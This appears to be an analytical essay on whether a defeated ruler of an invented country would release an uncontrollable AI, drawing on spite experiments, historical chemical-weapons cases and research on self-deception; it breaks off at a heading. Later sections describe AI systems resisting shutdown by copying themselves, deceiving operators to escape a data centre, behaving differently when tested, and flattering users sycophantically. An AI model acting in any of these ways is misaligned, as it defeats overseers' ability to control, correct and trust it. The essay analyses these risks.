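Games played for small sums cannot measure how much suffering people think their enemies deserve. In one survey, 3,082 adults in six countries answered questions about the most extreme case, unbearable pain that never ends. The questions included whether they favoured creating a hell, wanted a system for such punishment and would create one themselves.

The researchers kept 1,084 respondents after excluding people who failed attention checks, did not report answering honestly, gave no valid age or gave percentages that clearly contradicted each other. They then counted only those who agreed with a question, chose "forever" as the length of the punishment and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved unbearable pain forever.

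| Share who met all three conditions | United States, United Kingdom, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured creating a hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| Wanted a system of eternal punishment | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| Would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

People who favoured creating a hell tended to score higher for sadism (a correlation of 0.25). They were also more likely to agree with statements typical of fanatics, such as that some sources of knowledge are always correct and should never be doubted (correlations of 0.26 to 0.37). These correlations are modest, so plenty of people who were neither sadists nor fanatics probably favoured creating a hell too.

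The researchers warned readers to interpret the results cautiously. People answer abstract hypothetical questions unreliably, and paid online respondents may click through them quickly. The samples did not represent whole populations, and translation may have changed the meaning of some questions. The data from Pakistan were the weakest, because only 13 per cent of respondents there passed the checks. In the Pakistani sample, 51 per cent agreed with creating a hell, and 10.5 per cent also met the other two conditions.

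The survey is also an imperfect guide to the president's choice. It asked only about people who deserve punishment, not about bystanders, and respondents lost nothing by agreeing.

### Whether leaders are different

Rulers may be more spiteful than the public. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, focus on four personality traits:

- **Machiavellianism** is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends, combined with an obsession with power or wealth.
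- **Narcissism** is an inflated sense of one's own importance and an excessive need for admiration.
- **Psychopathy** combines callousness and impulsiveness with a lack of guilt.
- **Sadism** is pleasure in other people's suffering.

Althaus and Baumann think that Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein, Pol Pot and many other dictators clearly had such traits to a high degree. People with these traits often crave power and may be better at getting it, so they suggest that such people "might even be overrepresented" among political, military and business leaders.

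The experiments offer some evidence that these traits are linked to spite. Raihani and Deutchman found more destruction among people who scored high on the first three traits, according to Jeon and Mago, who describe the evidence on personality in general as decidedly mixed. In Abbink and de Haan's experiment, for instance, people who took more risks in lotteries were no more destructive than others.

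A particular ruler's traits are much harder to establish. Althaus and Baumann concede that judgments about the personalities of people long dead are uncertain, and that historians may notice cruelty more readily in rulers who did great harm. That would make the argument partly circular, because the diagnosis would be based on the atrocities it is meant to explain. Some of the evidence also comes from witnesses with their own interests. One example of Hitler's sadism is that he loved a film of the executions of the men who had tried to kill him in 1944, and had it played again and again. The source is Albert Speer, his armaments minister, who tried to distance himself from Hitler after the war.

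Living rulers are no easier to assess, because psychologists rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires. A clever person can fool these, and the most dangerous people have the most reason to try.

Even if dark traits are common among rulers, they would not all lead to revenge in defeat. A sadist who expects to die within days would see little of the suffering an AI caused. A narcissist may want to punish those who humiliated them, but may also want to be admired after death, which requires survivors. Unprovoked spite could also be more common among rulers than among other people and still be rare. If rulers were five times as likely to show it as the students tested by Staněk and colleagues, fewer than one ruler in ten would do so.

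### From the laboratory to the bunker

Several features of the experiments probably make people look more destructive than they would be with a dangerous AI. The victims lose only a few pounds or euros. The experimenter offers the option to destroy, which suggests that using it is acceptable. Some players may be bored, since Müller and colleagues found less destruction when people had something else to do. Karakostas and colleagues' analysis of money-burning and joy-of-destruction games also found that people destroyed money less often when they had to pay to do so.

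Other features have the opposite effect. Most players have no history with their victims, whereas the president has watched the invaders bomb the capital. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories, so laboratory rates are not necessarily an upper limit, even for small sums.

Laboratory players also usually have a future to think about, and a defeated leader who expects to die may not. In Abbink and Sadrieh's game, the rate of destruction rose sharply in the last round, when the victim could no longer retaliate, in both the open and the hidden version.

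The money-burning game is also a small test of whether people do more harm when they have nothing left to lose. Players could not finish with less than zero, so anyone who expected the others to wipe out their earnings could burn other players' money for free. Among the players who burned money, those who ended up bankrupt destroyed only about 12 per cent more than the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Zizzo and Oswald also found that bankruptcy was about as common among players who burned nothing as among those who burned money. But the players may not have foreseen their bankruptcy, and even those who lost all their winnings went home with £3.

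## What have leaders facing defeat done with their worst weapons?

A few rulers have faced losing their countries while holding nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. None is known to have used them solely to make the victors suffer. But their reasons for holding back varied, and some would not apply to a leader with a dangerous AI.

### Hitler's nerve agents

German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun and sarin in the 1930s, and by 1945 Germany had made roughly 12,000 tonnes of tabun, which kills within minutes. The Allies had no nerve agents and did not know that Germany did. According to a US Army textbook quoted in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017), German nerve agent attacks "would have been devastating" and might have changed the outcome of the war. Yet German forces never used nerve agents against Allied troops or cities, and historians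 know of no order from Hitler to do so. He can hardly have had moral objections, since his regime was murdering people with gas in the death camps.

On 15 May 1943 Hitler discussed chemical weapons with his advisers at his headquarters in East Prussia. Otto Ambros, who oversaw chemical warfare work at the company IG Farben, described the meeting after the war, when he was a defendant before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. HistoryNet retells a fuller version from the memoirs of Speer, the armaments minister. Ambros warned that the Allies could make far more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler replied that Germany had a monopoly on tabun. Ambros said that foreign chemists probably knew about it too, because a description of tabun had appeared in 1902 and sarin had been patented. Ambros was wrong, so Hitler may have held back partly for fear of a weapon his enemies did not have.

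Ambros also told the Nuremberg Military Tribunal that some people around Hitler would have been glad to use gas, and that the suggestion came up again in August 1944. Neither he nor Speer is a neutral witness, because both stood trial at Nuremberg and looked better for having helped keep the nerve agents out of the war.

Several of the usual explanations for why Hitler didn't use gas fit the start of the war better than its end. Legro (2000), a political scientist, points out that many of the newest agents were not in deliverable form in 1939, and that Germany's early victories and a shortage of raw materials then made gas a low priority. *The Nazis developed sarin gas but Hitler was afraid to use it* adds that gas would have contaminated ground that German troops needed to cross quickly as they advanced. By 1945 those troops were retreating, and contaminated ground would have slowed the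 armies pursuing them. The same article finds little or no solid evidence for the popular idea that Hitler avoided gas because of his experiences in the First World War.

Fear of retaliation is a better explanation, at least until the last months. Legro thinks it significantly influenced the armed forces, and the toxicologist David Moore, whom Hot Air quotes, thinks it influenced Hitler himself. But in April 1945 Hitler was preparing to kill himself. Concern for the German people cannot have stopped him, because in March he had ordered the destruction of Germany's bridges, factories and power stations, an order that Speer obstructed.

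By then Germany was also losing the means to use gas. The Red Army had overrun the main tabun factory, the air force had little fuel, and the Allies controlled the sky. An order from Hitler to use it might have achieved little, but that does not explain why he apparently never gave one. Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons, called the question "a real mystery".

### Castro's letter to Khrushchev

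In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. Fidel Castro wanted the missiles used, but Soviet officers commanded them, so on 26 October he wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

In *Fidel Castro's Letter*, Castro expected an American attack within 24 to 72 hours, most likely air strikes but possibly a full invasion. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he wrote, the Soviet Union must never let them strike first with nuclear weapons. He argued that such an invasion would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever", and that there would be no other solution, however harsh and terrible this one was.

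Schneider (2009), in *Deterrence and Saddam Hussein*, cites Castro and his brother as zealots who urged the Soviets to fire the missiles even though doing so would probably destroy Cuba. Schneider leaves out that Castro's letter asked for a nuclear strike only if Cuba was invaded. Castro called such a strike self-defence.

Castro knew what a nuclear war would mean for Cuba. On 31 October 1962 he wrote to Khrushchev that Cubans had understood they would be annihilated in such a war and had still not asked him to remove the missiles. Thirty years later, at a conference in Havana, Castro discussed the crisis with Robert McNamara, who had been US defence secretary at the time. By McNamara's account, Castro said he had recommended using the missiles and that Cuba would have been totally destroyed. In 2010 Castro told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that his recommendation had not been worth it.

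Castro wanted to save the Soviet Union from a first strike and to end what he saw as a permanent threat, so his reasons were not purely spiteful. But the case shows that a leader can accept the annihilation of their own country. In the earlier formula, this means that a high expected loss to his own side did not restrain him. He also didn't mention in the letter what a nuclear war would do to countries outside the dispute.

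We cannot know whether Castro would have given the order himself. Asking for a strike is easier when somebody else has to decide, and Khrushchev decided against it. He wrote to Castro on 28 October, in *Letter from Khrushchev to Fidel Castro*, that the Americans had guaranteed not to invade, and the invasion that was supposed to trigger the strike never happened.

### Saddam Hussein's missiles

Saddam Hussein had his own weapons and gave detailed instructions for using them. In January 1991, a US-led coalition was about to drive his army out of Kuwait, which he had invaded the previous August. Saddam often recorded his meetings, and the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004) includes a partial transcript of one from that January.

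At the meeting, Saddam told his son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who ran Iraq's weapons industry, to make sure the chemical and germ warheads were ready. He wanted germs that would last for many years. The targets were Riyadh, Jeddah and all the Israeli cities, especially Tel Aviv. If the commanders no longer heard Saddam's voice, they were to take the order to attack from somebody else. Iraq's leaders would never lower their heads, he said, "even if we have to destroy everybody".

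That remark sounds spiteful, but when someone at the meeting asked when to use the weapons, Saddam said only if Iraq was obliged to and there was a great necessity, according to *Why Saddam never used chemical arms* (Buch and Sagan, 2013). Buch and Sagan argue that he was keeping the weapons as a last resort, to deter the Americans and Israelis from using similar weapons and to stop the coalition from marching on Baghdad.

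Iraqi officials gave inspectors a similar explanation in 1995. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), they admitted that Iraq had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents just before the war. They said commanders had advance authority to launch chemical and biological warheads if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. The inspectors did not accept this as proof that the weapons were only for retaliation. Some documents indicated that Iraq had deployed its chemical weapons in a way that suited a surprise attack.

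The CIA thought it "virtually certain" that Saddam's forces would use chemical weapons if an Allied offensive pushed them back, according to the US Department of Defense's *Scuds and Chemical and Biological Weapons*. The ground offensive drove them from Kuwait in 100 hours, but they did not launch the expected chemical attack.

### Why Saddam held back

The most widely accepted explanation is that the United States frightened him. In early January, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva and warned that if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons, Americans would demand vengeance and remove the regime. Aziz told PBS in 1996 that using such weapons against such an enemy would have been unwise, a remark quoted in Isegoria's *Saddam Hussein feared a U.S. nuclear strike during the Gulf War*.

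Researchers who have studied the captured Iraqi records are less convinced. Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, concludes that American and Israeli threats did little to stop Saddam from using the weapons against Israel. Buch and Sagan note that Aziz refused to deliver a warning letter from President George H. W. Bush, and that Saddam ordered his forces to prepare the weapons days after Baker's warning. Bush also warned in the letter against destroying Kuwait's oil fields. Saddam's troops set fire to the wells anyway, which did not help him keep Kuwait.

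The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) summarises a talk by David Palkki, who helped to run an archive of the Iraqi records. He found that the usual explanations were not enough, even in combination:

- **Nuclear retaliation.** Saddam thought that the United States might use nuclear weapons whether or not he used his own, and he prepared to evacuate parts of Baghdad.
- **Removal of the regime.** He believed that the Americans had wanted to overthrow him since the late 1970s, so a threat to do so told him little.
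- **Technical problems.** Kamel had reported that the weapons were ready, and Iraq successfully fired missiles with ordinary warheads at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

The coalition had not bombed all the weapons either. According to Health.mil's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Biological Agent Exposure*, American intelligence heard after the war that biological weapons had survived undamaged in hiding places, but inspectors never found them.

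After American soldiers captured him in 2003, Saddam explained why he had not used the weapons in 1991. He said that Iraq's sovereignty had not been in danger and that people would have called him stupid if he had used them. He asked another interviewer, "Do you think we are mad?" and said that using them would have discredited everyone who had supported Iraq. As a prisoner facing trial, he had every reason to sound sensible, but his answers fit the condition he had set in private in January 1991. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so he never had to decide whether to carry out the threat.

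### Sarin against the rebels

Within days of the ceasefire, Saddam faced a more immediate danger, a revolt in all but two of Iraq's provinces. A former member of the chemical weapons programme later told American investigators that the regime was shaking. According to the CIA report, Kamel ordered his officials to prepare the nerve agent VX for use against the rebels. There was none, so he asked for mustard gas, but his side rejected it because it leaves traces that the coalition might have detected, and chose sarin instead.

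Around 7 March 1991, Iraqi helicopters began dropping sarin bombs on and around the city of Karbala. Estimates of the number dropped range from 10 to 32. Most of them probably failed to work properly because they were designed to be dropped from fast aircraft at higher altitudes. Saddam Hussein's regime then switched to tear gas and crushed the revolt.

The same regime held back its chemical weapons from the coalition that was defeating it in Kuwait but used them weeks later on rebels who might have overthrown it. The rebels could not retaliate in kind, and the regime took care to hide its actions from those who could. This is how a ruler behaves when he wants to survive. A ruler who mainly wanted revenge would have had more reason to attack the coalition.

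In 2003 the coalition did come for Saddam himself. A British intelligence assessment from before the invasion, quoted by the Iraq Inquiry, predicted that he would use whatever chemical and biological weapons he still had late in the ground campaign or "as a final act of vengeance". It added that this would depend on whether he could deliver them and whether his commanders would obey. The prediction was never tested, because Saddam had no significant stocks left. Several former officials told the CIA's investigators that he would have used such weapons if he had still had them, but they were describing an attempt to stop the invasion and save the regime, not revenge.

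### Gaddafi and Assad

Muammar Gaddafi, the ruler of Libya, agreed in 2003 to give up his chemical weapons. When an uprising began in February 2011, about half his mustard gas was still in storage, but Libya had destroyed the bombs it had declared for delivering the gas. The new government later found several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard gas that he had hidden from inspectors. There is no confirmed case of his forces using mustard gas during the war, in which NATO aircraft controlled the sky. Rebels captured and killed him in October 2011.

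Bashar al-Assad of Syria was much more willing to use chemical weapons. In August 2013 his forces killed hundreds of people with sarin in Ghouta, near Damascus, and he then agreed to surrender his arsenal. Buch and Sagan warned that December that he might keep some of it as insurance. International investigators later blamed his forces for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. He fled to Russia in December 2024, when a rebel offensive reached Damascus after less than two weeks. There were no confirmed chemical attacks in his final days in power, though nobody outside the regime knew how much of his arsenal he still had.

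The list omits leaders who fell more recently but, as far as anyone knows, had no weapons of mass destruction. Soldiers drove Andry Rajoelina from office in Madagascar in October 2025, and American forces seized Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela in January 2026.

| Leader | Weapons available | Order or request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, 1962 | Soviet nuclear missiles, not under his control | Asked for a nuclear strike if the Americans invaded | No invasion and no strike |
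| Hitler, 1945 | Nerve agents, but few ways left to deliver them | None known | Not used |
| Saddam, January–February 1991 | Chemical and biological bombs and warheads | Told commanders to be ready in case of great necessity | Not used; the coalition stopped short of Baghdad |
| Saddam, March 1991 | Sarin bombs | His regime ordered attacks on rebels | Used to stay in power |
| Gaddafi, 2011 | Stored mustard gas and some hidden shells | None known | No confirmed use |
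| Assad, 2024 | Possibly some remaining chemical weapons | None known | No confirmed use; he fled abroad |

### How rare is a final act of revenge?

Four leaders had such weapons when they faced defeat or overthrow, leaving out Castro, who had none of his own. None of the four used them purely for revenge. If half of all leaders in this position took such revenge, the chance of seeing no instance in four cases would be only 6 per cent. If one in three did, the chance would be 20 per cent, and if one in ten did, it would be 66 per cent. The record therefore makes it unlikely that most defeated leaders would do this, but four cases are too few to distinguish a rate of one in ten from one in a hundred.

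A few more cases would not change this much. Japan's leaders in 1945 could be a fifth case, since they had biological weapons and their officers had planned to spread plague in California. Mikhail Gorbachev commanded thousands of nuclear warheads when he lost power in 1991, and he handed the launch codes to Boris Yeltsin. But Gorbachev faced neither an invading army nor execution, so his restraint is weak evidence of what the president of the invented country would do.

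The four cases are also less informative than they look. Saddam stayed in power in 1991, Assad could flee to safety, and Gaddafi had few usable weapons. Only Hitler was certain of defeat, did not intend to survive it and still had a large stock of a terrible weapon, though he may have lacked the means to use it effectively. The cases therefore include at most one good test of what such a leader would do, and nobody fully understands the result.

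A stronger pattern in the record is that these rulers used chemical weapons when they expected to gain something. Saddam used them for years against Iran and believed they had held off its larger army. He and Assad both used them against rebels who could not retaliate with chemical weapons of their own. On this evidence, a defeated president is more likely to release an AI in the hope of being rescued than out of spite.

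### Which restraints would also apply to an AI?

Fear of retaliation would restrain some leaders, but it would be weakest near defeat, when they would be most likely to release the AI. Hitler in 1943 still had cities and armies to protect from Allied gas, while a president whose capital is about to fall has much less to lose. Saddam's restraint in 1991 is even less reassuring, because he was saving his weapons in case Baghdad was attacked, and the president's capital is already under attack.

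Schneider points out that nobody can be certain when deterrence has worked, because success means nothing happens. He also lists situations in which it can fail, including with leaders who believe their regime is about to fall and with zealots who will stop at nothing to destroy a hated enemy, and the president could fit both descriptions.

Losing the means to attack would restrain the president much less than it restrained Hitler or Gaddafi. A chemical attack needs filled munitions, working aircraft or guns, and crews who know how to use them. Iraq's forces still had all of these when they attacked Karbala, but the attack went wrong because the bombs did not suit the helicopters. The president needs only a network connection, passwords and servers to release the AI. Bombing the data centre would not stop copies already abroad.

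Fewer people would also be able to disobey an order to release an AI. A former Iraqi artillery officer told the CIA's investigators that units that received chemical ammunition in 2003 would have buried it rather than fired it. Dozens of officers and soldiers would have had a chance to disobey in this way. The president may need only a few engineers to release an AI, although if any one of them refused, it could matter more if nobody else knew how to carry out the order.

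An offer of exile gives a leader a future worth protecting, so it could restrain a president with an AI as much as one with sarin, and perhaps more. An uncontrollable AI could spread to the country that had offered the president refuge, whereas sarin dropped on Damascus would not have harmed anyone in Moscow.

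## Would the leader believe that the AI could be controlled?

The record of defeated rulers suggests that a leader would be more likely to release the AI in the hope of rescue than for revenge. That hope requires some belief that the AI will do what the leader wants. In the invented country, the chief engineer has warned that nobody will be able to regain control of the system. The president could understand the warning and still expect the AI to obey. That would be self-deception, which means holding a belief because it is comforting or useful, despite evidence one would otherwise accept.

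### What hope is worth to someone who is losing

People enjoy or dread the future before it arrives, and *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) builds a model of belief on this fact. Someone who expects a good outcome feels better today, whatever happens later, but the same belief can also lead to worse decisions. In the model, people hold the beliefs that give them the highest average well-being over time. A little optimism usually makes people feel much better and only slightly worsens their decisions, so most people are somewhat too hopeful. Beliefs are least accurate when mistakes would do the believer little harm and hope makes the believer feel much better.

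Suppose, as a simplified example with invented numbers, that the president values staying in power at 1, a prison cell after surrender at 0.1 and execution at 0. The AI has a 2 per cent chance of saving the regime, but the president can come to believe that the chance is 50 per cent. A realistic president surrenders, and both the wait and the outcome are worth 0.1. A hopeful president releases the AI and enjoys a wait worth 0.5, followed by an outcome worth 0.02 on average. These two values average 0.26, so the president is better off hopeful than realistic. If the invaders offered an exile worth 0.4, realism would be better.

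Brunnermeier and Parker suggest that people think harder, and judge the odds more accurately, when they have more to lose from being wrong. In their model, only mistakes that would harm the believer restrain belief. A president who expects to be hanged has little left to lose, even if everyone else has a great deal, so he may not judge carefully whether the AI could be controlled.

In the model, people cannot believe in the impossible. They can exaggerate their chance of winning a lottery, but only if they hold a ticket. The president may no longer have any chance of victory with a shattered army, but might have one with a powerful AI that nobody fully understands. The model also predicts that otherwise cautious people will take a bad bet if it offers a small chance of a very large gain.

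Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, describe how people protect a belief they want to keep. Some avoid information, like the many people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free and accurate test. Others hear bad news but do not change their minds. Still others treat their own actions as evidence, like patients who do something strenuous to prove that they are well. To keep believing that the AI could be controlled, the president could cancel the engineers' next test, dismiss the AI's attempts to copy itself as a software fault, or give it a small task and treat its success as proof of loyalty. Intelligence offers little protection against this kind of thinking, since in studies that Bénabou and Tirole review, people who did best on tests of reflective thinking were more likely than others to explain away unwelcome evidence on politically charged questions.

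There is experimental evidence that dread causes some of this. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 people had to identify patterns, some of which could mean an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the patterns that meant something bad, especially when the patterns were ambiguous. Paying them for accuracy helped only if extra effort could make the pattern clearer. They showed no wishful thinking when they stood to gain money, which suggests that it came from fear rather than greed. The engineers' test results are similarly ambiguous, since both an obedient AI and a deceptive one could behave well in the data centre.

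However, a shock in a laboratory is a mild threat, and the wait for it is short. In *Groupthink*, a model of collective denial, Bénabou (2013) notes that people benefit more from hope the longer they wait for the outcome. A false belief that the AI could be controlled would therefore be more likely to form over months of losing than in the last two days before the capital falls.

### The feeling of being in control

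A leader could overrate their own influence over the AI as well as its chance of success. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting to succeed more often than the objective odds justify. She predicted that people would feel it when a game of chance resembled a game of skill by including competition, choice, familiarity or active involvement. In her best-known study, people who had chosen their own $1 lottery ticket wanted almost $9 on average to sell it, while people who had been handed one wanted about $2.

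The president's situation has all four features. There is an enemy to beat and a decision to make, and the president may have spent years on the AI programme. But later research has weakened the case that choice causes the illusion. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) ran 17 experiments and found that choosing rarely made people more confident unless it improved their chances. Clark and Wohl (2021), reviewing Langer's work, write that the psychological mechanisms behind the illusion "remain elusive".

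Clark and Wohl also give an everyday example that may fit the president better. People in a hurry press the "door close" button in a lift even when they know it is disconnected. They may not believe it works, but pressing it feels better than standing still. A president could order the release for the same reason, without any clear belief about whether the AI could be controlled.

The president also has more reason than a gambler to believe in their own control, because a lottery player never influences the draw, while the engineers can switch the AI off as long as it is in the data centre. The president's mistake would be to assume that the engineers could still do this after the AI has money, network access and copies abroad.

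### Hitler's wonder weapons and missing armies

Hitler put his faith in new weapons long after Germany had begun to lose. According to Speer, a film of a test launch in July 1943 convinced Hitler that the V-2 rocket could decide the war. Each V-2 carried about a tonne of explosives, while a single large Allied air raid could drop thousands of tonnes. The rockets killed thousands of people from September 1944 onwards but did not stop the Allied advance. Jet fighters and new submarines raised similar hopes but arrived too late or in too small numbers to fulfil them.

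He also placed his hopes in armies that had little real strength. On 21 April 1945, as Soviet troops entered the outskirts of Berlin, he ordered the SS general Felix Steiner to attack from the north and save the city. Steiner had only a few weak units and did not attack. When Hitler's generals told him so the next afternoon, he flew into a rage and said that the war was lost. Yet he was soon counting on another army, under Walther Wenck, and on the evening of 29 April, the day before he killed himself, he was still asking where Wenck's leading troops were.

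Dictators often hear too little bad news because their subordinates are afraid to deliver it, and the delay in telling Hitler about Steiner fits that pattern. But Hitler also received plenty of warnings, and his refusal to accept them seems to have been a bigger problem than a lack of information. Heinz Guderian, the army's chief of staff, recalled showing him figures for the Soviet forces massing in the east during the winter of 1944–45. Hitler dismissed them as the greatest bluff since Genghis Khan. In March, Speer told him in writing that the economy would collapse within four to eight weeks. Guderian and Speer both wrote memoirs that made them look clear-sighted, so their accounts may not be fully reliable.

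Subordinates may also come to share the leader's illusion. In Bénabou's model, each member of a group decides whether to accept bad news, and the decision depends on what the others will do. If the president is realistic, a minister whose life depends on the president's choices can accept that the AI is uncontrollable, because the president will act on the warning. If the president is in denial, accepting the warning means accepting that the president is about to make a fatal mistake, so denial is more comforting for the minister too. Denial spreads downwards because leaders affect their subordinates more than their subordinates affect them. Bénabou cites evidence that people who packaged mortgages for a living were more likely than outsiders to buy a house at the peak of the American housing bubble, which suggests that they believed what they were selling.

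This makes advisers less useful as a check. A frightened adviser may tell the truth when promised safety, but an adviser who believes in the AI will keep recommending it.

Hitler's case does not show that losing an illusion leads to revenge. He lived for eight days after saying that the war was lost and apparently never ordered a last attack with nerve agents, although he had few means left to carry one out.

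### Obedience, mercy and recall

A leader could believe that the AI will obey, that it will spare the leader's own side, or that somebody can recall it. Any of these beliefs could make releasing the AI seem reasonable, but each appeals to leaders with different aims.

If the leader believes that the AI will obey, releasing it looks like a way to win. Under the condition for release worked out earlier, believing that there is a one-in-ten chance of victory can lower the enmity a leader needs from 1 to 0.67. The AI's past behaviour will seem to support the belief that it will obey, but Rendall and colleagues point out that the most advanced systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

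A leader who expects the AI to harm only the enemy might release it even without believing in victory, because concern for compatriots would no longer hold them back. The leader may expect this because the AI was built at home, speaks the national language and has been trained to treat the invaders as the enemy. But an AI could harm people without hating them. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking's comparison with people who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant because the ants are in the way, without bearing them any malice. If an AI did harm by taking over computers, electricity or money, it would have no particular reason to spare the country that built it.

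Leaders who would never knowingly accept a disaster are tempted to release the AI if they believe they can recall it. They can then think of release as a temporary punishment, or as a threat they can withdraw once the invaders leave. The earlier case had a 10 per cent chance of victory, a 20 per cent chance of disaster and no extra punishment for failure. If the leader believed that half of the disasters could be stopped in time, the required enmity would fall from 0.67 to 0.5.

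Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people could simply pull the plug on a superintelligent AI. They argue that it would resist, because being switched off would prevent it from achieving almost any goal. It could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. A less capable system might be easier to stop, but the president has ordered the engineers to disable the shutdown controls. The president could then recall the AI only by telling it to stop, and a president who expected that to work would have to believe that the AI would obey.

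### Revenge presented as rescue

A president who wants revenge may find it easier to believe that the AI could rescue the country. People usually want to think well of themselves, and Bénabou and Tirole write that "the thinnest of veils" will often hide a selfish motive from the person who has it. In experiments they review, people used flimsy excuses to justify dishonesty, or had someone else make decisions that would harm others.

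The president's excuse could develop in small steps. The president might first want the invaders to suffer, then notice that the AI could damage their supply lines, and then add a railway junction to the AI's list of targets. The list now looks like a military plan, and the president can treat having written it as proof of a military purpose, without needing to lie to anyone else. Even a tiny chance of saving the capital would let the president think of the order as a duty.

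The excuse could also help the president recruit engineers who would refuse to take part in an act of revenge but might agree to help save the country. A president who sincerely believed in the rescue would be better at persuading them. Bénabou and Tirole cite the theory, associated with the biologist Robert Trivers, that people evolved the capacity to deceive themselves because it helps them convince others.

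An investigator could look for signs that the president was protecting the belief in control from contrary evidence. Bénabou and Tirole note that someone who has merely made a mistake should welcome more evidence, whereas people get angry when others challenge beliefs they cherish. If the president shouted at the chief engineer for proposing another test, that would suggest that the belief met an emotional need, but it would not show whether the need was to escape dread or to justify revenge.

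### Releasing the AI without illusions

A truly spiteful leader does not need to believe that the AI could be controlled. If the leader wants to ruin the victors, an uncontrollable AI may even be preferable, because the victors couldn't stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists deliberate release by someone who wants to do harm as one of the ways people could lose control of AI. It mentions ChaosGPT, an AI agent that a user instructed in 2023 to cause harm. ChaosGPT achieved nothing, but its user did not have to believe it was safe in order to run it.

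This leader could still be mistaken about other things, such as how powerful the AI is or whom it will hurt, but proof that the AI was uncontrollable would not be a reason to keep it locked up. Showing the president the engineers' test results can therefore help identify the motive. A president who then cancels the order was probably relying on being able to control the AI, but one who goes ahead may be either spiteful or unwilling to believe the results.

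Leaders without spite can also knowingly release an AI that they might not be able to control. Rendall and colleagues quote an argument from *Superintelligence Strategy* based on the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who could not bear to fall behind a rival might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of AI. If several powers did so, the result would be "global Russian roulette". *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who set the acceptable risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

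Officials who reason like this recognise the danger but judge that defeat would be bad enough to justify it. Self-deception can still make this position easier to hold, because people who say they would rather die than lose may not expect to die. An official who formally accepts a 10 per cent risk may privately treat it as zero.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) tested how people behave in an AI race when they know the risks. Participants were recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The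 player in front at the end won 100 units of experimental money, or the two split it if they were level.

Unsafe choices increased the risk of a setback that would wipe out a player's earnings. A player who chose Unsafe every time faced a risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and people who took more risks in a separate gambling task did not choose Unsafe more often. The finding in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers designed after seeing these results. Across 2,888 decisions by 338 players, those who had fallen behind tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

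That finding is fragile. It was clearest when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, and even then it was statistically significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. In a simpler version that did not distinguish between the players' previous choices, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The opponent's behaviour was a much more reliable predictor. Seeing the opponent choose Unsafe roughly doubled the odds that a player would choose it in the next round.

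The rules also gave losing players a good reason to take risks. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and collect the higher payoff, with no risk unless they caught up. This resembles gambling for resurrection and can be explained without any illusion. The players knew the odds, and an accident would not have hurt anyone else. The experiment therefore gives modest support to the idea that losing encourages risk-taking, but it provides no evidence about whether losing distorts beliefs about control.

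### Would AI advisers feed the illusion?

A president in 2026 might consult an AI about the decision, and AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) tested 11 models and found that they approved of users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

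A leader who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic may still be misled by one. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra et al., 2026) modelled a perfectly rational user talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The user could become confident in a false belief even if the chatbot never stated a falsehood, because it could choose which truths to mention. Warning the user about sycophancy did not remove the danger.

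These studies did not involve rulers or wars. An AI adviser could also be more honest than a human one, because it has no career to protect and no family for the president to threaten, and the engineers could instruct it to argue against every plan. But an AI that disagrees with the president is easier to replace than a general who does. Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders who do not recognise the limits of AI may rely on its judgement too much in a crisis.

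The risk is greater if the adviser is the AI that the president might release. A misaligned system that needed to get out of the data centre to achieve its aims would have reason to assure the president that it would obey. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, a researcher on long-term AI risk, who imagined a superintelligent AI sending its code to foreign governments with a promise of world domination. Gloor thought the best targets would be governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain", a description that fits a government about to lose its capital.

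### Would accidents make the belief harder to hold?

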